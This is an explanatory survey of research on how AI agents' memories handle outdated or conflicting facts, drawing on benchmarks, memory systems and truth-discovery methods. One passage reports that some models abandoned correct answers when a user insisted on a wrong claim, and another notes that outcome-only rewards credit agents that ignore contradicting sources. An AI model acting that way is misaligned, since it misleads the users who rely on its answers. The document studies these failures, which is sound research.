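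The retrieved passages contained both old and new values, with nothing to show which was newer. In the study's pilot, agents that instead reread all the earlier conversations in order succeeded on 95% to 100% of these tasks. Keeping old values evidently did little harm as long as their order was clear. On the simplest customer-support tasks, however, rereading everything cost about twice as much per session as using a store of current facts.

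Outdated values that remain in view can lower a model's accuracy even when the current value comes first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) isolated this effect using real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Two memories returned the same statement first for all 468 questions, but one also returned more outdated versions further down. When the statements had no dates, these extra versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 points for another.

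This is strong evidence for removing old values, or at least dating them, when a fact has one current value. Murshed takes the current value from Wikidata, a public database, and the statements reach the memory in chronological order. But with the museum's two routes, an old copy can arrive after a new one, and if members and the public have different hours, both values are current.

Overwriting also requires matching a new statement to the old one about the same fact. In Murshed's test, a memory that matched exact names returned the current value first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name. This fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone. A museum that calls itself "the gallery" on one page could cause the same problem.

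The opposite mistake is to merge facts that should stay separate, such as closing times for members and the public. *LatticeMind* (2026) includes tests for this mistake in software projects, where the production, staging and preview versions can have different settings at the same time. *TOKI* (2026) defines a contradiction as two facts with the same subject and property, different values, and overlapping periods of validity. By that definition, the museum's two closing times would contradict each other unless the memory recorded which visitors each one applied to.

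### The case for keeping versions

If a memory system overwrites a correct value by mistake, the agent can't recover that value from memory, as *MoM* (2026) points out. Repeated rewriting also introduces errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that small mistakes built up as a model kept revising its memory, and that forbidding it to rewrite entries in place raised performance by 6.8 points.

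Keeping versions makes the agent's context longer, but how much depends on what the agent keeps. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) reports that accumulating full page observations roughly tripled the context in a twenty-step task and drew the model's attention to outdated pages. Short notes add much less. After 30 steps, AMBER's prompt was about 7,400 tokens long, compared with 4,000 for the overwriting agent and 90,000 for one that kept its full history.

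A versioned memory still needs a way to present the versions it keeps. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that if a memory only adds entries and never marks any as replaced, later agents may find contradictory facts and have no principled way to choose between them.

One possible compromise is for the agent to overwrite a stored fact only with a newer one from the same route. In the museum example, the memory would then have two entries, 5 pm from the index with the date of the copy, and 6 pm from the live page with the date of the latest visit. If the museum extended its hours to 7 pm, the live entry would change and the index entry would stay at 5 pm until the search engine crawled the page again. The agent would lose the museum's earlier live hours, but it could still tell that the two routes disagree.

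## Do agents notice when what they remember no longer holds?

An agent's note that a museum closes at 5 pm doesn't change when the museum extends its hours. The agent can learn that the note is out of date only by comparing it with newer information or by doubting it enough to check the page again.

Website tests of whether agents notice outdated memories have mostly covered how to use a site, such as which button opens which page. The closest tests of remembered facts cover details about people, such as where a user lives or how they get to work.

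### Knowing how a site behaves

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a memory system can turn records of past visits into the knowledge an experienced colleague would have. Its 451 questions are about simulated sites: a shop, its administration pages, a forum, and the workplace system ServiceNow. The sites differ from their public versions, so general knowledge helps little. Without the records, the best of seven models correctly answered only 14.1% of the questions it was asked.

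The memory system reads the records in order, either 100 of them (about 25 million tokens) or around 500 (about 115 million). It then receives a question and returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, which a separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, uses to answer the question.

The questions cover five abilities: recalling what pages contain, tracking how pages change, knowing the steps of common tasks, avoiding recurring pitfalls, and recognising false premises. The second, "dynamic state tracking", means knowing what an action does, not noticing that a site has changed since the last visit. For example, one question is which two links appear when a shopper narrows a list of products by price. The answer, "Remove This Item" and "Clear All", is the same on every visit.

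These are the scores on dynamic state tracking for four memory systems. The researchers designed the two called AgentRunbook.

| Memory system | 100 records | About 500 records |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search for similar page records | 42.5% | 40.5% |
| AgentRunbook-R, which searches page records, notes and descriptions of changes | 58.3% | 61.4% |
| Codex, a coding agent that searches the records as files | 67.0% | 64.6% |
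| AgentRunbook-C, a coding agent with added instructions and tools | 72.4% | 70.1% |

AgentRunbook-R stores a short description of what each action changed. Without these descriptions, its score with 500 records fell from 61.4% to 49.6%. Agents apparently do better when their memory states each change explicitly than when they have to infer it from two separate pages.

Premise awareness is closer to noticing that a memory no longer holds. Premise-awareness questions assume something false about the site, and the model has to say so; answering only "unknown" gets no credit. The main results don't include a separate score for premise awareness. The percentages for the other four abilities fit groups of 189, 127, 106 and 29 questions, which add up to 451, so the false-premise questions are probably counted in those four groups.

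In the error analysis, AgentRunbook-R made no progress on questions with false premises, because it hands over whatever evidence looks relevant and the answering model may then use it to answer the question as asked. AgentRunbook-C, which instructs the coding agent to point out when the evidence contradicts the question, did better.

Still, a premise that was never true of a site is different from one that used to be true. In the test, the sites' facts never change in a way that would make an early record less reliable than a late one. Wu and colleagues list reliance on stale observations among the risks of lasting memory, but their questions don't measure it.

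### Old instructions on an upgraded site

In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) tested what happens when a real application changes. They took 180 tasks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and let agents build up a memory on version 15.7. They then upgraded the site to versions 16.11 and 18.9 with GitLab's own procedure, which kept the projects and other data but changed the interface.

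The study compared three memory methods, all using the same model. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores reusable procedures, and ReasoningBank stores reasoning strategies. SKILL.nb, the researchers' own method, stores procedures that mix written instructions with code. The table shows how many of the 180 tasks each method solved on version 18.9 when it started without any memory and when it used its memory from version 15.7.

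| Memory method | Fresh start | Old memory |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |

The results on version 16.11 were similar. SKILL.nb solved 111 tasks from a fresh start and 108 with its old memory, while the other two methods lost at least 10.6 percentage points.

A likely reason, judging from the logs, is that the old memories contained both identifiers of particular buttons and procedures that depended on the page layout. In version 15.7, for example, an agent opens a project's history by clicking a link that shows the number of commits (saved changes), such as "48 Commits". Versions 16.11 and 18.9 instead have a "History" button, which is in a different place in each version.

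These results do not establish that an old memory is worse than none. The agents that started fresh could apparently build up notes as they worked, and no agent without a memory attempted the upgraded site, so the comparison is between old notes and new ones. The researchers also restored the old memory before every task and discarded anything learned afterwards. An agent in real use might have corrected its notes after the first few failures.

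SKILL.nb avoided the loss because it checks its procedures as it runs them. Before and after each step, a small program tests something visible in the browser, such as the address, a piece of text or the value in a form. A failed check signals that the stored procedure is out of date, so the model doesn't have to notice this itself. If the stored code for a step no longer works, the agent follows the written instructions for that step. If those fail too, it has only the step's aim, such as "open the project's history", and has to work out how to achieve it.

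On a set of 258 harder tasks, removing the checks lowered SKILL.nb's success rate from 38.4% to 32.6%. Without the checks, updates to the memory also broke 18.6% of previously solved tasks, up from 3.3%.

A memory can also get worse when the site stays the same. In another experiment, the agents attempted 812 tasks five times, with reworded instructions and different starting pages each time. AWM's success rate fell from 46.4% in the first round to 39.4% in the fifth, and ReasoningBank's fell from 49.8% to 45.2%. SKILL.nb's rose slightly, from 53.7% to 55.7%. El Hattami and colleagues think memories without checks often absorb harmful updates.

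### Skills that still run but no longer help

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) compared four methods that learn skills on one version of a site and reuse them on another. The benchmark has 355 tasks on GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing software WordPress. Each task keeps the same goal, objects and definition of success between versions. In some conditions, pop-up windows also block the agent.

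| Method | Original site | Changed site | Changed site with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 41.2% | 19.1% |

The last column provides little evidence about outdated memory, because pop-ups lowered success rates about as much on the original site. ASI's success rate there fell from 53.7% to 24.4%.

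Even the drop between the first two columns is hard to attribute to expired skills. On the changed sites, ASI used a learned skill about once in ten tasks, and roughly one in seven of those calls failed. That makes one or two failed calls per 100 tasks, while the success rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The changed sites may have been harder, or the skills may have stopped being useful without producing errors. Testing an agent without learned skills would help separate these explanations, but the main results don't include one.

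SkillWeaver's success rate halved on the changed site, yet only 2% of its skill calls failed. Evidently a skill can run to the end without getting the agent any closer to its goal, so an agent that waits for an error message before doubting its memory would keep using it.

Another method tested keeps the learned skills fixed but checks candidate actions against the current page before choosing one. With ASI's skills and GPT-5 mini, it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 33.2% on the original site with pop-ups, but only from 42.8% to 43.3% on the changed site without pop-ups. Checking whether an action is possible helps with a visible obstacle, but it seems to help much less when the action is still possible but no longer the right one.

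### Habits from training

An agent's expectations about websites can also be built into the model itself. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces. The first imitates the early web, and the fifth imitates a modern site with icons and pop-up advertisements. On two of the sites, the sixth is plain and minimal. Each of the 231 goals is repeated across the six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. People completed 97.1% of the tasks they tried.

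The researchers trained small open models on successful runs from some of the six versions, then tested the models on all six. These are the success rates of Qwen-3 4B.

| Trained on | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| v1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| v1 to v5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

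Training on the oldest version barely helped there and halved the model's success on the fifth. The table includes the untrained model, so we can see this harm more directly than the other two tests of redesigned sites allow. Training on five versions helped even on the sixth, which the model had never seen.

These habits are harder to correct than a note in a file, because the model has no list of them and no record of which version each came from. How much this matters in practice for larger models is uncertain, since the study trained only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

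In all three tests of redesigned sites, the facts the agent needs stay the same. An agent that can't find the museum's opening hours after a redesign might realise that something is wrong. If only the closing time changes, every remembered click still works, so no failed click alerts the agent to the change.

### A cyclist with a broken leg

The clearest test of whether agents notice expired facts is *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which deals with facts about users. It contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later statement undermines an earlier one. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they say they broke a leg playing basketball and ask how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but a sensible assistant would stop suggesting bike routes for a while.

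In each scenario, the later message, combined with common knowledge, must imply that the earlier belief no longer holds, but no message may say so openly, as "I no longer cycle" would. Language models generated the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The two messages appear in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in total.

In half of the scenarios, both messages are about the same thing. For instance, a user who lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

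The researchers ask three separate questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, these could be:

- **A direct question.** Does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **A question with an outdated assumption.** Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **An ordinary request.** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

This table shows the share of correct responses, averaged over the two kinds of scenario. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini, and the other rows are models that received the conversation history itself.

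| System | Direct question | Outdated assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ordinary models by a wide margin. It usually recognised an expired memory when asked about it, but usually went along with the old belief when that belief was built into the question. Users often ask questions like this. Someone who asks "Can I get to the museum before it closes at 5?" is unlikely to be corrected if the agent accepts 5 as the closing time.

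Indirect changes, where one change affected another, were harder than direct ones, where both messages were about the same thing. On direct questions, Gemini scored 69% for indirect changes and 92% for direct ones. None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so current scores may well be higher.

### Finding the update and not using it

A memory system could fail these questions because it never finds the later message. To see how often this happens, Chao and colleagues looked at the 20 entries LightMem retrieved for each question.

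| | Update among the entries | Old memory ranked first | Wrong even with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Outdated assumption | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Ordinary request | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

The last column covers only the cases in which LightMem had retrieved the update. In the cyclist's scenario, a failure here would mean that the model had the update about the broken leg but still planned the week's commute as if the leg were fine. Better search alone would therefore do little. If LightMem had found the update for every ordinary request and its failure rate had stayed at 78.6%, it would still have got only about 21% of them right.

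The wording of the question affects what the system retrieves. A question that mentions cycling brings up the old message about cycling, because that message resembles the question more than a message about a broken leg does. An ordinary request about the week's commute gives the old message less of an advantage, but most answers to such requests were still wrong.

LightMem could have detected the conflict earlier, when it stored the later message. In 60.5% of cases, the old memory was among the three entries it recalled then. It classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update, so most of them stayed in the store beside the newer message, not marked as outdated.

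Something similar may happen inside a model that reads the whole history. The researchers measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models. Attention is roughly how much a model draws on one part of a text while processing another. The models showed little sign of connecting the later conversation to the earlier one while reading it. When they answered ordinary requests correctly, they tended to draw relatively more on the later conversation. The samples were small (at most 20 cases per group), and this correlation can't show what caused the right answers.

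### Has the memory really expired?

Some of the scenarios are debatable, which the scores don't reflect. In one of the paper's examples, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in their boot. The assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved away. But the user could also be on holiday in Arizona, so it would be reasonable for the assistant to ask.

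The cyclist's case is different because a broken leg interrupts a cycling habit without necessarily ending it. An assistant that deletes the habit from its memory will be wrong again if the cyclist resumes riding a few months later. A maintenance plan for the bike might be useful in the meantime.

The test also barely measures false alarms, because all 400 scenarios contain a change. A system that too readily declared memories out of date would lose few points. If a museum changes its hours twice a year, an agent that doubted every note about them would do a lot of unnecessary checking, and would annoy users if it told them about its doubts.

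A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades 95.8% of the time. Grading errors therefore probably don't explain most of the low scores, though it is easier to disagree about what counts as a good answer to the ordinary requests.

### Deciding when the news arrives

CUPMem, the researchers' own memory system, tries to settle conflicts when new information comes in, before anyone asks a question. It sorts memories into categories such as health and daily routine. When a message arrives, it works out what has changed and collects older memories from the same category, from other categories the change might affect, and from a search of the whole store. A language model then decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown.

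Given the broken leg, CUPMem would check the user's health, then routines that depend on it, including the commute. It could mark the cycling habit as stale and leave the current way of getting to work unknown. When a later question assumes that the user cycles, the system blocks that assumption.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from questions with an outdated assumption, where CUPMem scored 76.5% and Gemini 22.0%. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored 37.5%, well below Gemini's 63.0%. It rejected outdated beliefs much more reliably than it planned around new ones. A stronger underlying model might close that gap, but the paper reports CUPMem's results only with GPT-4o-mini.

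CUPMem also costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, and it depends on categories that its designers chose in advance. Chao and colleagues describe it as a prototype for this particular problem.

### When the older fact comes back

*STALE* tests one change per scenario and notes that real conversations may involve repeated updates. The tests of redesigned sites also move an agent from one version to another, and they treat the current version as the one it should use. None of the five tests described here has an agent move back and forth between two routes on the same site that give different facts.

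The earlier example of four visits to the museum showed that trusting the latest reading can fail when a fact depends on the route. The table compares that case with three others. In each, an agent has read the museum's page on four days and must now give the closing time from memory.

| Earlier readings | Explanation | Good answer | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live 5, live 5, live 6, live 6 | The hours changed | 6 pm | 6 pm |
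| Live 6, index 5, live 6, index 5 | The index has an old copy | 6 pm | 5 pm |
| Public 5, member 6, public 5, member 6 | Members can stay longer | Depends on the user | 6 pm |
| Live 5, live 5, live 5, live 5 | Nothing changed | 5 pm | 5 pm |

The rule gives the right answer in the first and last rows, fails in the second, and is right only for members in the third. It would score perfectly on a test made up of cases like the one in the first row.

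Like an overwriting memory, CUPMem could fail on the second row by retiring the correct time whenever the index supplied its old copy.

SKILL.nb's checks would have a related problem if someone used them to verify facts. A check that the page still shows "6 pm" would pass whenever the agent visited the live page and fail whenever it read the indexed copy. The failures would show that something was wrong, but an agent that looked only at the latest one would probably conclude that the museum had shortened its hours.

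Researchers could adapt the existing test sites to study this. In *TIMEWARP*, each site's interfaces run on a lightweight shared design that lets researchers swap one for another. A modified server could choose the interface based on the visitor's user-agent string, and researchers could change the agent's string between visits. They would also have to make some facts differ between the interfaces, because all six currently give the same ones.

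## What helps agents find and reconcile contradictions?

An agent can fail to handle a contradiction at four points. It may never receive the second version, receive it without noticing the conflict, believe the wrong version, or fail to record the outcome for its next visit. Most remedies address only one of these failures. For example, a method for judging sources can't help an agent that has received only the version of the museum's page that lists 5 pm.

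### Seeing both versions

If the second version is newer, a fresh fetch will usually reveal it. Of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only Anthropic seems to let developers request one. However, in address tests by Chen and colleagues, all three services treated an address with an extra query item, such as x=1, as a new page. An agent could therefore add a meaningless item to the museum's address to make the service download the page again. This takes one more request and a short wait, and it could fail on sites that reject unfamiliar addresses.

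Fetching a fresh copy doesn't help if the museum's server gives AI fetchers one closing time and people another. The agent then has to compare copies of the page requested in different ways. The service's declared fetcher and the user's own browser would make a good pair, because neither has to be disguised as something else. Checking every page this way would at least double the number of requests, so it makes more sense to check only the one or two facts that the answer depends on. xAI's service already requests a page about six times from different networks, and comparing those replies would take little extra work. But that would mainly reveal differences between regions, not between what agents and people are shown.

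Comparisons can also raise false alarms, as Lane's first test of Time's pages did. Even when a difference is real, the agent can't tell from it alone which version is right.

Giving an agent more search results may not help much. Pagadala and colleagues, whose study of self-correction was discussed earlier, raised the number of results per search from five to 20 for two agents whose conversations contained a wrong answer. The agents' searches found a larger share of the pages containing the right answer, an increase of 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

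When the researchers listed the right page first, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of attempts. This placement raised accuracy over unaided search by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be chance. Putting the decisive passage into the agent's context raised accuracy by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. A fetch tool that finds two versions of a page should therefore probably give the agent both texts side by side, rather than a link to the second one.

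The drawback is that something has to pick the passage, which in the experiment happened before the agent started. Nemotron was right in 21 of the 26 attempts that produced a readable answer, so most of its remaining failures came from searching until it hit the limit.

### Noticing the conflict

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction. On CONFLICTS, asking models to name the type of conflict before answering raised the share of appropriate replies by 9 percentage points. Training is a more lasting alternative, but it requires a way to recognise good behaviour.

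A reward model scores another model's answers during training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. For search agents, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right, so an agent gets full marks for the correct closing time even if it ignored a page that contradicted it. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained a reward model to judge the use of evidence instead. It makes up to six checks and stops at the first failure:

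1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited documents support the claim.
3. Those documents have independent origins.
4. If the retrieved documents conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. The answer attributes each side of the conflict to its sources. If there is no conflict, the answer must not overstate what the sources agree on.
6. If there is a conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, recency and consistency.

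The score is the number of the first failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all.

Zhao and colleagues first applied the checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had already passed a correctness test, but 85 cited several pages that went back to a single origin. Among the answers that reached the fourth check, 32 missed a conflict and 22 acknowledged one. Only five answers to questions with conflicting documents passed every check.

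The researchers then used their reward model to train Qwen3-8B. The search results were fixed, so training could change only how Qwen wrote its answers. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged Qwen's answers to 512 questions before and after training.

| First failed check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2. Two documents | 42 | 4 |
| 3. Independent origins | 123 | 172 |
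| 4. Conflict acknowledged | 63 | 110 |
| 5. Sides attributed, or agreement not overstated | 53 | 123 |
| 6. Sources weighed | 20 | 33 |
| None | 25 | 50 |

After training, Qwen's average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and twice as many answers passed every check. But much of the improvement came from more answers citing any documents at all. Before training, 161 answers reached the fourth check, and 63 of them (39%) missed a conflict. After training, 316 reached it, and 110 (35%) missed one. The comparison is rough because different answers reached the check each time, but it provides little evidence that Qwen became better at noticing conflicts.

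The reward model itself takes fairly little compute to run. It has only 4 billion parameters and generates about 2,100 tokens per judgement, and it gives the right score on 83.9% of the researchers' benchmark. The best model they tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 86.6% but used more than six times as many tokens. Training Qwen still took around 300,000 calls to the reward model.

The order of the checks is a problem for contradictions within one website. Suppose an agent answers, "The live page gives 6 pm, and an older copy gives 5 pm." This is a good answer, but it fails the second check because only one document supports 6 pm, so it gets no credit for reporting the conflict. A reward for such cases would have to check for conflicts first. It would also need a separate test of correctness, because these checks measure how well an answer fits the retrieved documents, not whether it is true.

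### Correcting an earlier answer

An agent may have to contradict an answer it gave a user yesterday, such as 5 pm. Pagadala and colleagues tested this with four open models that had no search tools. They gave each model passages containing the right answer, along with a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier. In one condition the wrong answer appeared as the model's own confident reply, and in another the user insisted on it and asked for confirmation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving the models the same passages without the wrong answer.

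| Model | Model had stated the wrong answer | User insisted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |

After making a mistake, three of the four models did almost as well as if they had never made it. When the user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss failed to give 67 correct answers that it gave otherwise. It repeated the user's claim in only 19 of those cases and abstained in 34. Some of these abstentions may have been refusals to confirm the claim, which are better for the user than agreement.

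The earlier answer did more damage when the passages were on topic but didn't contain the right answer. Gemma abstained on 383 such questions when the conversation included no previous answer, but it repeated its own wrong answer on 160 of them when that answer was included. An agent that has found only weak evidence about the museum might therefore stick to 5 pm when it would otherwise have abstained.

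One possible remedy is to give the model the same passages in a new conversation, without the old answer. The results suggest that, when the evidence is good, this would recover about 16 points for Nemotron and very little for the other three models. It requires a second reading of the passages, and it can't help if the agent never found the right page, which was common in the tests with search tools. In those tests, Nemotron adopted the wrong answer on 21 questions and hadn't found the right page for any of them. Qwen3.5 had found it for eight out of ten but opened it for only three.

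### Weighing the sides

Database researchers worked on conflicting sources long before language models were applied to the problem. Their methods, known as truth discovery, estimate which sources are accurate and which claims are true. Each estimate depends on the other, since an accurate source makes mostly true claims, and a claim is more likely to be true if accurate sources make it. The methods start with a guess, for example that all sources are equally accurate, and update the two estimates in turn until they stop changing.

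*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) extended this to sources that copy from one another. In its first example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two sources copied a third, including its mistakes, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five. The paper's method gets all five right.

The calculation is short. If a source is right with probability A, and a question has n possible wrong answers, the source's support multiplies the odds of its answer by

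nA / (1 − A).

Suppose the museum closes at either 5 pm or 6 pm, so n = 1. A page that is right 80% of the time contributes 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a page that is right 90% of the time contributes 0.9/0.1 = 9. If three independent 80% pages give 5 pm and one 90% page gives 6 pm, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 9 in favour of 5 pm, a probability of 64/73, or about 88%.

If the three pages are copies of one page, they should count only once. The odds then become 4 to 9, and 6 pm is the better answer, with a probability of 9/13, or 69%.

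An agent usually can't be sure whether pages are copies, so Dong and colleagues count a possible copy as a fraction of a vote. In one of their examples, any two of three sources have a 40% chance of being dependent, and a copier copies 80% of its values. The three sources together count as 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14 votes. With the museum's numbers, 5 pm would score 4^2.14, or about 19, against 9, so it would still win. It would lose if the three pages counted for less than about 1.6 votes.

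### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Two accurate websites will agree on most facts even if neither copied the other, so a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose independent pages are wrong 20% of the time, with ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent pages then make the same mistake with probability 0.2²/10 = 0.004. If one copies the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004, or about 0.161. One shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, compared with only 1.2 for a shared correct answer. In an example in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources that share four true values still have a 79% chance of being independent.

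Dong and colleagues tested their method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Correct author lists | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% | 0.2 seconds |
| Allowing for accuracy | 79% | 1.1 seconds |
| Allowing for copying | 83% | 28 seconds |
| Allowing for both | 87% | 186 seconds |

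The times are for an ordinary computer from 2009, so computing time is a small obstacle now. A lack of data is a bigger one. The method compares sources across many facts, so an agent that has read only four pages about one museum can't estimate how accurate each page is or whether the pages share mistakes. A search company could make these estimates in advance for many websites.

The method has other weaknesses. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes fails to detect copying when the copied source is good, because there are few mistakes to share. Dong and colleagues also assume that facts rarely change. A dozen travel sites may each have recorded the museum's old hours independently, and the formula would then count their agreement as strong evidence that those hours are still correct.

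A deceptive source can build up a good record, too. In a simulation with 25 other sources, four falsifiers that were otherwise accurate could overturn one true value, but overturning five took more than 700 falsifiers. A ticket seller who lies only about closing times would be closer to the easier, single-value case.

When one website gives two versions of a fact, the agent could treat each route as a separate source. Over many changing facts, a stored copy would probably be less accurate than the live page, so the agent would give the live page's answer more weight. This extends the method, and the agent would still give the wrong time whenever the live page was wrong.

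### Truth discovery with language models

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to documents. A language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. The system estimates how often each source agrees with the weighted majority on a set of test questions, then uses these estimates to weight the sources' votes on new questions.

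In one example, two sources date the return of a television series to November 2018, and a third gives the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote would pick 2018. The system chose 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the third at 0.89.

When GPT-4o-mini consulted all 1,000 sources, it used about 627,000 tokens per question and got 78.0% right. When the system consulted only the four most reliable sources with relevant documents, it used about 5,400 tokens and got 76.8% right. But its weighted vote counts every source separately, so three copies of an unreliable page would still get three votes. The system also has to update its reliability estimates regularly, and it could accept false information if someone hacked a reliable account.

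A simpler approach is to assign the weights in advance. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that multiplies each document's relevance score by a fixed reliability value for its source type, so that a clinical guideline can outrank an AI-generated post on the same topic. The method requires no change to the language model, but it can't distinguish between two versions of the museum's page, because both would get the same reliability value.

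Instructions can also change how a model weighs evidence. The rule to trust records over summaries did this in *DRNoise*, but such a rule helps only where it is correct.

### Recording what the agent found

After resolving a conflict, an agent may save a note such as "closes at 6 pm for members". The note is useful later only if the agent can tell which visitors it applies to. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a memory is relevant from whether it is admissible, meaning that the agent may use it for the present request. In one example, a user gives 7 March as a departure date, then later says that the original flight on 14 March is going ahead. The 7 March date is inadmissible if the user wants the current date for an out-of-office reply, but the agent would need both dates if the user asked how the plan had changed.

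The researchers check whether the memory belongs to the right person or project, whether the rules allow its use, and whether it fits the time the question is about. A memory that definitely fails any of these checks is inadmissible. If it fails none but some information is missing, it is unresolved. For the museum, an unlabelled note of 6 pm would be unresolved, because the agent couldn't tell whether it described members' hours.

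Parts of this have been tested, but on long personal histories rather than websites. The most successful remedy was to search only memories with a trusted label for the right person or profile. This raised the share of required memories among the top 20 results from 43.2% to 53.3% and cut similarity comparisons by 98.3%. It also made answers from three models 5.3 to 6.8 points more accurate.

The labels were complete and every required memory had the right one, so this filter could never remove anything the agent needed. In a test with deliberately damaged labels, the filter no longer reliably matched or beat an unfiltered search once 20% of the labels were missing or swapped. The filter also barely reduced the share of memories that didn't fit the time in question, from 1.9% to 1.7%. A separate filter for such memories slightly lowered the share of required memories that the system found.

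Models did badly when they had to judge from the text alone whether a memory was admissible. When they were allowed to wrongly reject at most 1% of the required memories, GPT-5.6 Sol detected no violations, and Gemini 3.6 Flash couldn't meet the limit at any setting. The test had only 72 cases, but the result makes sense, because the words "closes at 6 pm" don't show whether they came from a members' page or a stored copy. An agent therefore has to save the route, date and intended audience with the fact, since it can't reliably reconstruct them later.

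Such labels would also help a system like CUPMem, from the previous section. CUPMem settles conflicts as new information arrives, so without them it could retire a correct fact when an old copy turns up.

### Provenance from the website

*Data Fusion* (2015) distinguishes research on provenance, which mostly deals with existing records, from copy detection, which tries to infer missing ones. Websites could make that inference easier by publishing their provenance records.

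Bandara and colleagues, who proposed separate human and agent versions of web pages, also want pages to carry a cryptographic provenance chain, a record that software can verify of a page's origin and the documents it was derived from. Another label would show which of four levels of human supervision the page had. They are mainly concerned that AI systems increasingly read AI-written pages and use them to write more, so errors can circulate with no human source.

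Such a chain could also help an agent weigh conflicting claims. If three travel sites all cited the same old listing as the source of their closing time, the agent could count them as one source without having to look for shared mistakes. That would change the odds from 64:9 to 4:9.

Publishers would have to do most of the work of creating the records and keeping them accurate. Sites that copy without permission have little reason to declare it, so a missing chain wouldn't prove that a page was independent. A valid signature also doesn't make a claim true. If the museum's server sent 5 pm to AI fetchers and 6 pm to people, it could sign both pages correctly, and an agent that received only the 5 pm page would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.
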